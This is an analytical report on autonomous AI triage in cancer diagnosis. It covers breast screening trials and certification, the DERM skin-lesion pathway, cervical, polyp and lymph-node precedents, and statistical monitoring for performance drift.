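The Norwegian software dismissed a smaller share of cancers than Transpara 1.7 did in Córdoba, even though it removed more of the reading workload and all its images were tomosynthesis. AITIC's poor tomosynthesis result may therefore reflect the software version or its threshold more than the type of image. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since adding or removing three cancers would move the AITIC figure by 1.5 percentage points. A programme can't use the workload it hopes to save to estimate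 how many cancers the software would dismiss.

### A certificate for autonomous triage

Vara (2026) announced on 2 September that its software had received a CE mark for autonomous triage. A CE mark allows a company to sell a medical device in the European Union. The company describes the software as the first breast AI certified to report screening examinations as normal without a radiologist's review. At least one radiologist must read every examination the software does not classify as clearly normal. The certificate covers only organised screening, not examinations of women with symptoms. It also requires Vara to monitor the software for changes in performance, which the company does with its own system.

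Vara cites PRAIM as an important part of the evidence. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* objects that PRAIM did not test AI working without a radiologist, and this is correct, because radiologists read every mammogram and chose when to use the AI. The recalculation without the tagged mammograms is relevant to autonomous triage, but it counts only cancers that radiologists found, and some of those radiologists had seen the tag.

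The certified arrangement could also involve much less reading than Eisemann and colleagues assumed in their recalculation. They kept two radiologists for every mammogram that the AI did not tag, but the certificate requires only one. If a programme dismissed 56.7% of mammograms and had one radiologist read the rest, reading would fall by 78%, more than in any of the four studies.

Vara's figure of 461,818 women is correct. It is the number left after the researchers excluded 1,276 women with cancelled examinations or missing results. The Next Web also questions this figure, which it could not find in the paper. Vara has not named the organisation that assessed the software for the certificate, which is a more important gap.

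### Who must read a mammogram

National rules determine who has to read a mammogram, even when a CE mark allows a company to sell an AI product for the task. In the German programme, a binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, which rules out both a single reader with AI and autonomous triage. Eisemann and colleagues call for guidelines to define when AI-supported reading could replace double reading, after the risks and legal implications have been assessed.

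The German rule has large practical consequences because the software is already in use. Vara says more than half of the country's organised screening uses its products, though The Next Web found the company's own figures vary. An earlier certificate covers the software's use as an independent second reader, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software*. If the guideline changed, many sites could reduce reading quickly, before anyone knew how this affected interval cancers.

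England also requires two readers. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove. The federal Mammography Quality Standards Act requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms, so autonomous triage would probably need a change in the law as well as approval of the software. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software used in AITIC, states that neither the software's American clearance nor its current CE certificate covers autonomous use.

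The European Union's AI Act will add a requirement for human oversight of AI in medical devices, which The Next Web reports will apply from 2 August 2028. Oversight need not mean that someone looks at every image. Vara argues that its monitoring system provides oversight by returning a site to full reading when performance moves outside set limits. If regulators accept that argument, the Act will not stop a country from allowing mammograms to go unread by a person.

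### EDITH: the British trial

EDITH, the largest trial so far, began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026. It will run at about 30 sites across the UK and cost £10 million. NHS England expects nearly 700,000 women to take part over three years, according to *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, while the ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, gives a target of 660,000. Women take part unless they opt out.

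The trial randomises clinic days, so all the women screened at a site on one day are in the same group. The three groups are of equal size. In the first, two experts read each mammogram without AI. In the second, an expert reads each mammogram, then the AI looks for cancers the expert may have missed. In the third, the AI reads first and sorts mammograms into high and low risk, much as in MASAI. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, confirms that a human expert will read every image and that human arbitration will determine the final decision.

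Each site uses one AI tool, chosen at random from the approved ones, and runs all three groups, so comparing reading with and without AI at the same site should be fair. It will be harder to compare the tools, because each will be used at different sites with different scanners and readers. The researchers have tested four AI systems. If they use all four equally, each would have seven or eight sites.

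The University of Warwick, which co-leads the EDITH trial, says its main outcomes are cancer detection and recall. Those results will come first, but they can't show whether any extra cancers were worth finding. The researchers will also follow the women for four years after screening, so if recruitment takes three years as planned, full interval cancer results will not be ready until about 2033.

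Those results should be much more precise than MASAI's. At the 40-month rate that Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues found at one UK site, each EDITH group of 220,000 women would have about 1,040 interval cancers. If two groups had the same true rate, the confidence interval for their ratio would be about 0.92 to 1.09, or slightly wider after accounting for clinic days. EDITH could therefore rule out a 10% rise in interval cancers, which MASAI could not.

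The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The College's president, Stephen Harden, told LBC that the breast radiology workforce had grown by an average of only 2% in the past five years (*NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*). Most of the radiologists due to retire by 2030 will have left before EDITH can report its interval cancers, so the NHS may have to decide about single reading using only detection and recall results, or recruit more radiologists in the meantime.

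### One reader, or none

The case for using one reader instead of two is fairly good, provided that the reader has AI support and the highest-risk mammograms still get a second reader. MASAI tested this arrangement, and its results make a large increase in interval cancers unlikely. A programme with different software, a different threshold or a much higher recall rate would still need to test the arrangement locally. PRAIM adds little evidence on using one reader, because two radiologists still read each mammogram.

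None of the four studies shows what happens to women when no radiologist reads their mammograms, because radiologists had read the mammograms that the AI would have dismissed.

The possible harm is large enough to matter but hard to measure. The 11 cancers dismissed in AITIC amount to 0.35 per 1,000 women screened. If all of them had been diagnosed before the next screen, they would have added 20% to the interval cancer rate in MASAI's control group, which equals that trial's non-inferiority margin. On the same assumption, the 45 in PRAIM, or 0.10 per 1,000, would have added about 6% to that rate. Some would have grown slowly enough for the next screen to find them, so the true increases would be smaller. A trial the size of MASAI could not reliably distinguish either increase from no change.

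The two studies also give different estimates of the effort needed to avoid that harm. At 41 seconds per reading, double reading of the dismissed mammograms took about 41 hours for each cancer found in AITIC and about 133 hours in PRAIM, excluding recalls. A programme might reasonably keep double reading at 41 hours per cancer but give it up at 133. To find out which figure applied to its own software and scanners, it could run the AI silently before letting any mammogram go unread. Comparing interval cancers would take longer, and to do it fairly, researchers would have to randomise some women to a group in which no one reads the low-risk mammograms. EDITH does not include such a group.

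## Evidence from skin, cervical, bowel and lymph node diagnosis

Skin cancer services in the NHS have gone further than breast screening. Some hospitals have begun to let DERM, an AI system made by Skin Analytics, close cases that no dermatologist sees.

### DERM, from referral to discharge

UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions referred to* (2025), guidance from NICE, which advises the NHS on new technologies. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and 6% of those turn out to be cancer. Melanoma causes most skin cancer deaths. Squamous cell carcinoma occasionally spreads. Basal cell carcinoma, the most common type, is almost never fatal but can destroy surrounding tissue.

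After an urgent GP referral, the patient goes to a photography clinic, where staff take a magnified picture of the lesion with a smartphone and a special lens. DERM then assigns the lesion to one of seven categories: the three cancers, three conditions that can precede or resemble cancer, and benign. If a lesion has features of several categories, DERM reports the most serious. An NHS dermatologist reviews the images of every lesion that DERM does not classify as benign.

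Hospitals differ in whether they use a second read for the benign group. In a second read, a dermatologist under contract to Skin Analytics checks the images and either agrees to the discharge or sends the case to the hospital's own dermatologists. Without a second read, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice to come back if the lesion changes. Skin Analytics reports that 21% of patients at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital were discharged after DERM and a second read, and that the share could rise to 38% without the second read.

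DERM cannot assess lesions under a nail, on the palms or soles, or hidden by hair, scars or tattoos. *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral on the urgent* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026), an assessment funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), found that studies had excluded between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions. Their accuracy figures therefore apply to the easier part of the workload.

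### Certificates and NICE's conditions

Regulators sort medical devices by risk, from class I to class III. In February 2024, NHS England said that AI could make diagnostic decisions alone only if it had a British UKCA mark in class IIa or a European CE mark in class III, and the certificate covered that use. The two marks come from different rulebooks, so the same use can fall into different classes. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), by the consultancy Edge Health, found that DERM was the only skin cancer AI that qualified. It had the UKCA mark at the time, and NICE now lists a class III CE mark as well.

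A certificate allows a hospital to use DERM without a second read, but it doesn't settle whether the hospital should. In May 2025, NICE recommended DERM for three years while the company and the NHS collect more evidence. The conditions are:

- A healthcare professional must review the lesions of people with black or brown skin.
- Services must monitor DERM's accuracy regularly and add other safeguards, such as a second read, when necessary.
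- Skin Analytics must confirm each year that the evidence is on its way, or NICE may withdraw the recommendation.

The condition about skin colour reflects how little evidence there is. In one study that Walton and colleagues reviewed, 94 lesions on the two darkest skin types had a final diagnosis. These lesions included one basal cell carcinoma and one very early squamous cell cancer, and DERM referred both. Referring two out of two cancers is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 22%.

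NICE wants comparisons with teledermatology, in which a dermatologist reviews the photographs without AI. Only two studies had compared DERM with dermatologists on the same patients.

| Study | Dermatologists saw | DERM's sensitivity | Dermatologists' sensitivity | DERM's specificity | Dermatologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005 | Photographs | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
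| DERM-003 | The patient | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, but this is weak reassurance. The 95% confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity in DERM-005 was 84.7% to 98.1%, so the study could easily have missed a serious shortfall. NICE acknowledges that neither study tested for equivalence.

### The 2026 NIHR assessment

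The assessment by Walton and colleagues is older than its publication date suggests. They searched for studies in late 2023, and NICE used an earlier version of their report for its 2025 decision. Their main figures come from data that Skin Analytics supplied on patients in Birmingham and London up to September 2023. DERM had a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 65.4% for any skin cancer.

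If DERM had worked alone, it would have discharged 52.3% of the lesions it assessed. It would have wrongly discharged 0.8% of all lesions, which is about 15 of every 1,000 discharged. Of those 15, most would have been basal cell carcinomas, but about four would have been melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas.

The rate of wrong discharges may well be lower in ordinary practice. About 18% of the lesions in these data needed a referral, while nationally about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer. At 6%, the same accuracy would leave four or five wrong discharges per 1,000. That is still several times the one cancer per 1,000 found among low-scoring Norwegian mammograms, although a missed basal cell carcinoma usually does much less harm than a missed breast cancer.

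Walton and colleagues judged DERM promising but were uncertain about its effect on patients. They could not determine the accuracy of the whole pathway, including the dermatologists, because people discharged by a dermatologist had no further tests in the studies.

### Comparing 99.8% with 98.9%

The best-known claim for DERM comes from NHS England's 2024 report. Edge Health analysed 33,693 lesions from ten hospital services, including 835 melanomas. DERM labelled 26,944 lesions as something other than melanoma, but 59 of these were melanomas, giving a negative predictive value of 99.8%. The report gives a value of 98.9% for dermatologists who examined patients in person and concludes that DERM is at least as good.

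The report sensibly chose studies of dermatologists in which melanoma was about as common as in the DERM data (2.7% against 2.5%), because prevalence affects predictive values. But only two studies qualified, with 1,714 lesions between them. If 1.1% of the lesions that dermatologists cleared in these studies were melanomas, and melanomas made up only 2.7% of all lesions, they must have missed at least about a third of the melanomas. In DERM-003, dermatologists who saw the patient missed only 6% of skin cancers, so the benchmark is probably too low.

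The two figures also rest on different evidence. The review of dermatologists accepted only studies in which a laboratory had confirmed the melanomas. In the DERM data, most lesions that looked harmless had no biopsy, and a dermatologist's opinion was used instead. If DERM and the dermatologist both missed a melanoma, it counted as a correct result for DERM. This form of verification bias seems to matter here, because if dermatologists wrongly clear melanomas at a rate of 11 per 1,000, their opinion cannot prove that DERM's error rate is 2 per 1,000.

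However, the bias would have to be large to reverse the comparison. DERM would have had to miss about 240 melanomas beyond the known 59 for its predictive value to fall to 98.9%. DERM appears to have missed few of the melanomas that dermatologists or biopsies identified, but the data cannot show whether it is safer than a dermatologist.

The immediate danger was also smaller than a count of 59 errors would suggest. DERM had flagged 19 of the 59 melanomas as another suspicious condition, so a dermatologist would have reviewed them. It classified the other 40 as benign. At least 25 of those had not yet grown into the deeper skin, but one of the 40 was a nodular melanoma, a fast-growing type.

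DERM identified 106 melanomas that hospital dermatologists thought were benign from the photographs. The dermatologists had marked only four of these for discharge, so most of the patients would probably have had further checks anyway. Even so, DERM and dermatologists make different enough errors to catch some of each other's mistakes.

#### The company's later figures

Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* reports surveillance results for December 2023 to November 2025. The negative predictive value for melanoma was 99.9%, based on 89,790 lesions. Sensitivity was 97% for melanoma and 98% for squamous and basal cell carcinoma, all above the company's targets.

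NHS England's report gives an earlier sensitivity of 92.9% for melanoma, but comparing this with later results may overstate DERM's improvement. The report counted a melanoma as found only if DERM classified it as melanoma. Including the 19 that DERM flagged as something else raises the sensitivity to 95.2%.

The surveillance figures will become harder to trust as hospitals drop the second read. A melanoma that DERM classifies as benign can enter the figures only if someone finds it. Second readers used to find some of these melanomas within days, but without a second read the service must wait for the patient to return. Unless the company changes how it collects outcomes, DERM's measured sensitivity could rise because fewer people are looking for its mistakes.

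### What happened to discharged patients

No one routinely re-examined patients whose lesions both DERM and a dermatologist had judged benign. NHS England's report instead identified 24 people who came back with the same lesion. Eleven of the lesions were then diagnosed as cancer: six basal cell carcinomas, four squamous cell carcinomas and one melanoma. Some may have become cancerous after the first visit.

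These patients came back after an average of 16 months, while the accuracy data covered only 22 months. Many people discharged towards the end of that period had not had time to return. A count of returning patients also misses anyone who went to another hospital or had not noticed a change.

NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, a summary of a government-commissioned study of 9,649 patients at four NHS sites, allowed even less time for follow-up. It found no sign that second readers had wrongly discharged patients, based on those who returned within six months. The average return time was 16 months, so a six-month check would miss most returning patients. One hospital that was moving to autonomous use in 2024 planned to text patients six months after discharge, which has the same weakness. Checking all discharged patients against the national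 cancer registry for several years would be a much better way to find wrong discharges.

### What the second read adds and costs

Second readers in the four-site study were cautious. They overturned 754, or 36%, of DERM's discharges, which implies that they checked about 2,100. Hospital dermatologists then discharged 307 of the 754. Seven of the 754 patients had cancer, mostly basal cell carcinoma.

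The second read therefore found one cancer per 300 cases and overturned about 108 discharges for each cancer found. Skin Analytics charges £17 for a second read, according to NICE, so the readings alone cost about £5,000 per cancer found. In the Spanish AITIC trial of breast screening, double reading of the mammograms that the AI dismissed found one cancer per 1,800 women. The second read of skin lesions finds cancer more often than that, but most of the cancers it finds are far less dangerous than breast cancer.

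A second read may also catch a large share of the cancers that DERM misses. NICE cites an estimate, based on a pilot in Leicester, that a second read would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. The second reader would then catch about three of every five cancers that DERM classifies as benign.

#### Why the economic return rose in one setting and fell in the other

The four-site study also estimated the financial return on DERM, compared with seeing every patient in person.

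| Setting | Return per £1 with second read | Return per £1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital (secondary care) | £1.7 | £2.0 |
| Community clinic (primary care) | £1.1 | £1.0 |

The rise in hospitals is easy to understand, because the service saves the fee for the second read and hospital dermatologists no longer have to review the discharges that second readers overturned. In Leicester, where the return was 1.05, Skin Analytics says the evaluators also thought the cost of the second read had reduced the benefit.

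The fall in the return for community clinics is harder to explain, and the summary by NIHR ARC KSS gives no reason. Dropping a step can lower a return of £1.10 per £1 spent only if the service loses more than £1.10 of benefit for each £1 it saves. For that to happen, a second read would have to produce large savings, but its main effect is to send more people for further review.

The fall may not be real, because a change from £1.05 to £1.04 would appear as £1.1 and £1.0 after rounding. The community figures also come from a single site with 537 patients. A separate analysis in the same study, which counted effects on health as well as cost, found that dropping the second read slightly improved both at every site, including that one. The fall is therefore a poor reason to keep the second read in community clinics.

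The rise is not a strong reason to drop the check in hospitals either, because the researchers had little data on the harm from missed cancers. A model that includes little of this harm will tend to overstate the benefit of removing the check that prevents it. The researchers also estimated that teledermatology without AI could return £2.50 per £1, more than DERM in either form, although they warned that their data came disproportionately from the best teledermatology services.

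Many of the people involved want to keep the second read for now. In Leicester, only 17% of the consultants who answered a survey agreed that lesions DERM classified as benign did not need review by a dermatologist. Staff interviewed for NICE's evidence were more open to dropping the second read eventually if the data supported it.

### Cervical smears

Laboratories faced the same question about cervical smears in the 1990s. A smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, which a trained reader searches under a microscope for changes that could lead to cancer. One slide can hold tens of thousands of cells, and only a handful of them may be abnormal.

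To address human error, US rules require laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the cervical smears that readers call negative, including some from women at higher risk. Rescreening this sample can reveal a careless reader but leaves most of the missed smears uncorrected.

AutoPap, an automated microscope, first helped laboratories choose which negative cervical smears to rescreen. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration also allowed it to read smears before staff did. It ranked them by the likelihood of abnormality, and the laboratory could archive up to a quarter of them without human review. This autonomous triage came more than 25 years before Vara's certificate for mammograms.

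The British MAVARIC trial tested a later version of AutoPap and a rival system on samples from more than 73,000 women. Kitchener and colleagues (2011) reported the results in *Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology (MAVARIC)*. In the automated arrangement, software picked out small areas of each slide, and a person read the whole slide only if something in those areas looked abnormal. This was 60% to 80% faster than ordinary reading but found 8% fewer moderate or severe precancerous changes. The researchers advised against introducing it.

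AutoPap's successor also had a category for slides that needed no human review, which did better. If laboratories had archived those slides unread, and only for women attending routine screening, they would have missed less than 1% of the same changes. Most of the loss in detection came from slides that people examined only where the software directed them, so this partial human review was no safer than letting the software dismiss the clearest cases.

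England eventually removed most human reading by changing the test. Since the end of 2019, laboratories there have first tested each sample for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers, and examined the cells under a microscope only if the virus is present, so most women's cells are never examined. The evidence for this change was much stronger than for AutoPap. Ronco and colleagues (2014), in *Efficacy of HPV-based screening for prevention of invasive cervical cancer*, followed women from four randomised trials and counted later cancers instead of checking whether the new test agreed with human readers. They found that HPV testing gave 60% to 70% more protection against invasive cancer than smears did.

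### Small bowel polyps

During a colonoscopy, doctors usually remove every polyp and send it to a pathologist. Most polyps of 5 mm or less are either harmless or very early adenomas, and very few contain cancer. If the doctor could tell the type of these small polyps by eye, pathology would add little.

In 2011, the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy set two thresholds for managing small bowel polyps without pathology. Doctors may leave a small, harmless-looking polyp in the last part of the bowel if their confident judgements have a negative predictive value of at least 90% for adenoma. They may remove small polyps and discard them without pathology if the date they set for the next colonoscopy agrees with the pathology-based date in at least 90% of patients.

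AI narrowly meets the first threshold in some studies. Rondonotti and colleagues (2023) reported a negative predictive value of 91.0% in *Artificial intelligence-assisted optical diagnosis for the resect-and-discard strategy in clinical practice*. The confidence interval began at 87.1%, so the true value could be below the threshold.

AI also adds less than these figures suggest, because doctors can do nearly as well without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence–Based Optical Diagnosis of Neoplastic Polyps during Colonoscopy*, Barua and colleagues (2022) found that sensitivity for small adenomas was 88.4% without AI and 90.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. AI more clearly increased doctors' confidence, and they felt sure of their judgement for 92.6% of polyps with it and 74.2% without it. Doctors send fewer polyps to the pathologist when they are more confident, but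 this helps patients only if the additional confident judgements are correct.

The threshold is flawed because the same doctor using the same software could pass in one clinic and fail in another, depending on how common adenomas are. With the sensitivity and specificity that Barua and colleagues measured (90.4% and 85.9%), the negative predictive value would be 93% in a clinic where 40% of small polyps are adenomas, but 86% where 60% are.

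### Lymph nodes

When breast cancer spreads, it often reaches the lymph nodes in the armpit first. A pathologist examines the first of these nodes on an ordinary stained slide. If no cancer is visible, the laboratory usually adds a special stain that makes tumour cells stand out, which costs money and delays the result.

*Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases in sentinel lymph nodes* (van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2024) reports the CONFIDENT-B trial, which tested whether AI could reduce the use of this stain. A Dutch hospital assigned 190 specimens to be read with or without AI, alternating every fortnight. The software highlighted possible tumour on the ordinary slide. Pathologists reading with AI were about a third less likely to use the stain (adjusted relative risk 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.88), and the hospital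 saved about €3,000.

If the AI points out a tumour that the pathologist can confirm by eye, the stain is no longer necessary. Skipping the stain for this reason is much safer than skipping it because the AI has found nothing. The trial was small, not randomised and limited to one hospital, so it provides little evidence about rare errors. But a pathologist still read every specimen and could order the stain when in doubt.

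### Why some checks were easier to remove

The four cases differ less in how accurate the software was than in what happened after a mistake.

| Check removed | Likely result of a mistake | Next chance to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Second read of skin lesions that DERM calls benign | Usually a basal cell carcinoma, sometimes a melanoma | When the patient notices a change and returns |
| Human reading of the lowest-risk smears | A precancerous change, which usually takes years to become cancer | The next routine smear |
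| Pathology for polyps of 5 mm or less | A small adenoma left in place, or the wrong date for the next colonoscopy | A later colonoscopy, if the patient is due one |
| Special stain for some lymph nodes | A small tumour deposit missed, and possibly too little treatment | The stain itself, which the pathologist can still order |

Under the polyp threshold, up to 100 of every 1,000 polyps left in place may be adenomas. This is reasonable because very few of these adenomas would ever become dangerous, but the same rate would be unacceptable for melanoma. A predictive value that is acceptable for one disease therefore does not show what is acceptable for another.

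DERM's errors are rarer, but its safety net is the weakest of the four. A woman whose smear the laboratory archived unread would be invited back within a few years, whereas a patient whom DERM discharges receives only advice to watch the lesion. The patients most likely to be harmed are those who trust the result and stop watching. Hospitals could reduce this risk without restoring the second read for everyone, for instance by rephotographing lesions that fell just short of DERM's threshold a few months later.

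## Monitoring after review is reduced

Once clinicians stop reading the cases an AI system classes as negative, the service loses its quickest way of finding missed cancers. A second reader can spot one within days, but without that reader it is usually found only when the woman notices a symptom or returns for her next screen two or three years later. In the meantime, changes in patients, equipment, software or working practices may make the AI less accurate, a problem known as drift.

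Suppose the AI at one site dismisses 20,000 mammograms a year, half of all those taken there, and 0.5 per 1,000 of them show a cancer that radiologists would have found, so the AI misses 10 cancers a year. If the rate doubles, it misses 20 a year, but the extra 10 emerge slowly. The table assumes that a missed cancer is equally likely to emerge at any time in the two years after the mammogram.

| Time since the rate doubled | Missed cancers that appear if nothing has changed | Missed cancers that appear at the doubled rate | Women dismissed since the change |
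|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | 5.6 | 10,000 |
| 1 year | 10 | 12.5 | 20,000 |
| 2 years | 20 | 30 | 40,000 |
| 3 years | 30 | 50 | 60,000 |

After a year, the service would expect 12 or 13 cancers instead of 10. Chance would produce 13 or more in about one year in five, so no one could tell that anything was wrong. After two years, a total of 30 would look abnormal, because chance would produce a total that high only about 2% of the time. By then the AI would have dismissed 40,000 women at the doubled rate.

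In practice the change would be even harder to distinguish from chance, because radiologists would also have missed some of the interval cancers. At the rate Larsen and colleagues found with the newer version of Transpara, 20,000 low-scoring women would have about 17 of these, so the yearly total would eventually rise from 27 to 37 rather than from 10 to 20.

### Early and late signals

A service therefore has to watch for changes that might affect accuracy, without waiting for the cancers themselves.

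| Signal | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner model, software and dose settings | Same day | Many changes are harmless |
| Image quality | Same day | Good images can still produce wrong scores |
| AI scores and share dismissed | Same day | They don't show who has cancer |
| Recall rate | Days to weeks | It covers only the cases that clinicians read |
| Audit sample | Weeks for the readings, years for enough cancers | It contains very few cancers |
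| Interval cancers | Up to the next screen | They appear too late for many women |
| Cancer registry linkage | The follow-up period plus the registry's delay | It is the slowest, though the most complete |

A new scanner can immediately cause a large change in how many women the AI flags. Suppose a site that screens 160 women a day replaced its Siemens machines with Philips ones and kept the AI's threshold. At the rates Blum and colleagues found in Switzerland, the AI would flag about 8 women a day instead of 38. Anyone monitoring the share of women the AI dismisses would notice the change on the first day.

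Software changes on existing machines are easier to miss. Mackenzie and colleagues report that in the UK programme where the AI's recalls roughly tripled after an upgrade, the upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images in a way hardly visible to the human eye. They also examined 14 years of records from one physics department and found two to six software versions in use at once on its Hologic machines. The department tests each machine about every six months, but a program that reads every image's header could detect a new version the same day.

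Poor image quality may affect AI more than radiologists. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists*, the consistency of recall decisions for one of two AI systems was 75% on acceptable images and 68% on unacceptable ones, compared with 83% and 82% for radiologists.

When a service monitors an AI tool's scores, a high correlation with the expected distribution can hide a change in how many cases the service dismisses. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* (Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores at four American centres with a reference distribution. The correlations ranged from 0.975 to 0.998, and the researchers, who work for the company that makes the tool, concluded that it was behaving as expected. But if the share of mammograms with the lowest of ten scores rose from 40% to 45%, the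 correlation could still be 0.997, and a service that dismissed those cases would dismiss an eighth more women.

Recall and cancer detection rates are familiar to every screening service, but they provide little information about dismissed cases. If the example site normally finds 240 cancers a year among 40,000 women, doubling the number of missed cancers would reduce that to 230. This drop of 10 would be hard to distinguish from chance, which typically changes the yearly count by about 15.

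An audit sample does test the dismissed cases directly. At the normal rate of missed cancers, 1,000 audit readings a year would find one cancer every two years. At double that rate they would find one a year, which is too small a difference to detect in any useful time. The audit would reveal a serious failure much sooner. If the AI failed and the rate rose to 5 per 1,000, the audit would find its first cancer after about ten weeks on average.

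### Control charts and cumulative sums

All these signals vary from week to week, so the service needs a rule for deciding when a change is real. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, describes a method from manufacturing that sets statistical limits for the normal range and counts anything outside them as a breach.

A control chart is the simplest version. The example site screens about 800 women a week, and the AI normally dismisses 50% of them. A chart of the share dismissed takes four steps:

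1. Calculate the normal share from a period when the AI was working well (50%).
2. Calculate how much the weekly share varies by chance. With 800 women, the standard deviation is 1.8 percentage points.
3. Draw limits three standard deviations either side of normal, at 44.7% and 55.3%.
4. Plot each week's share and investigate any point outside the limits.

By chance alone, a point will fall outside these limits about once in seven years. The chart detects large changes at once but small ones slowly. If the true share rose to 53%, each week's point would have about a 10% chance of crossing the upper limit, so the chart would take about ten weeks on average to detect the change.

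A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small deviations over time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct declining performance, recommends it for subtle, gradual changes. To catch a rise from 50% to 53%, the service subtracts the midpoint, 51.5%, from each week's share. It adds the result to a running sum and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. The alarm sounds when the sum passes a chosen limit, here 5.

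| Week | Share dismissed | Share minus 51.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | −2.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 50.9% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 53.2% | +1.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 52.1% | +0.6 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 54.4% | +2.9 | 5.2 (alarm) |

None of these weeks would have crossed the control chart's limit of 55.3%. A second running sum, calculated the same way, would track decreases.

A lower alarm limit detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. These figures for the example site come from a standard approximation:

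| Alarm limit | Average delay after a rise to 53% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Under 3 weeks | 20 months |
| 5 | 4 weeks | 12 years |
| 7 | 5 weeks | 80 years |

*KAISEN* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a simulation with models that predict disease risk. In 48 runs, raising the alarm limit from four to eight standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11. But the average delay rose from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods, and the number of changes detected fell from 41 to 38.

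A low limit makes sense for a service that dismisses cases because a false alarm takes little time to check. Two radiologists would need about nine hours in total to read the site's 400 weekly dismissals, at the Norwegian average of 41 seconds per reading. False alarms will be more frequent than the figures above suggest, because those figures allow only for chance and the mix of women screened also changes from week to week. A service should therefore measure its own variation during silent running.

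#### Allowing for changes in patients

A change in the share dismissed may simply mean that younger or healthier women attended. A risk-adjusted CUSUM allows for this by comparing each AI result with the result expected from the patient's characteristics. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* to monitor two AI products on old chest X-rays from NHS hospitals.

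For each finding, such as a suspected mass, researchers used the patient's age and sex to estimate the chance of a positive AI result. They then kept a running sum to test whether the odds of a positive result had doubled. If the expected chance is 5%, doubled odds would make it 9.5%, so a positive result adds ln(9.5 ÷ 5), or 0.64, to the sum, and a negative result subtracts 0.05. The sum stays roughly level if there is one positive for every 13 negatives and climbs if positives are more common. A separate sum tests whether the odds have halved.

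The method needs no diagnoses, so it can run immediately. On 898 X-rays from one hospital group, it signalled a change for three findings from one product and one finding from the other. But Luis and colleagues had set each alarm limit to allow a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole study, and ran a chart for every finding in each direction. With 40 charts, two false alarms would be expected. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the four signals may therefore be due to chance.

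At one hospital group, the share of AI results that readers accepted rose from roughly 70% to more than 80% over ten sessions. This could mean that readers had learned when to trust the AI or that they had stopped checking it properly, and the data cannot show which.

### Google's NHS study

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the study of Google's AI in the NHS, gives the most detailed account of drift in breast screening. The AI did much better in the first of the study's two parts.

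The first part used 115,973 past mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. Of the 2,001 cancers, 336 were interval cancers and 789 were found at the next screen. The AI flagged about 1,083 of the 2,001 (a sensitivity of 0.541), and the first human reader flagged 874 (0.437). In a simulation, using the AI as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%, but increased arbitration readings by 60%. The gain in detection is uncertain because arbitrators rejected most of the AI's early detections in the companion study by Warren and colleagues.

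In the second part, the AI analysed mammograms from 9,266 women at 12 screening sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024, but its results did not affect their care. The researchers had set the thresholds using mammograms from around 2016. They planned to check the recall rate after two weeks, because it would be years before they knew which women had cancer. Their target was an AI recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's.

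| Service and threshold | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% | 5.3 |

Both services missed the target at first, so the researchers reset the thresholds. Service 1 then met the target, but service 2 still recalled far too many women. The first readers' recall rates also changed between the two periods, which shows that human readers are not a fixed standard for judging the AI.

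One likely cause was new equipment. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those screened on the older one. Human readers' specificity had also risen since 2016, and more of the women screened in the second period had cancer. The researchers think that adjusting the threshold can correct moderate drift but that large changes in imaging may require retraining the AI.

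The AI still ranked cases well after the shift. However, that finding is based on 73 cancers, all found within three months of screening, so it provides little evidence about cancers with low scores. Eight weeks was also too short to show whether the new thresholds would last.

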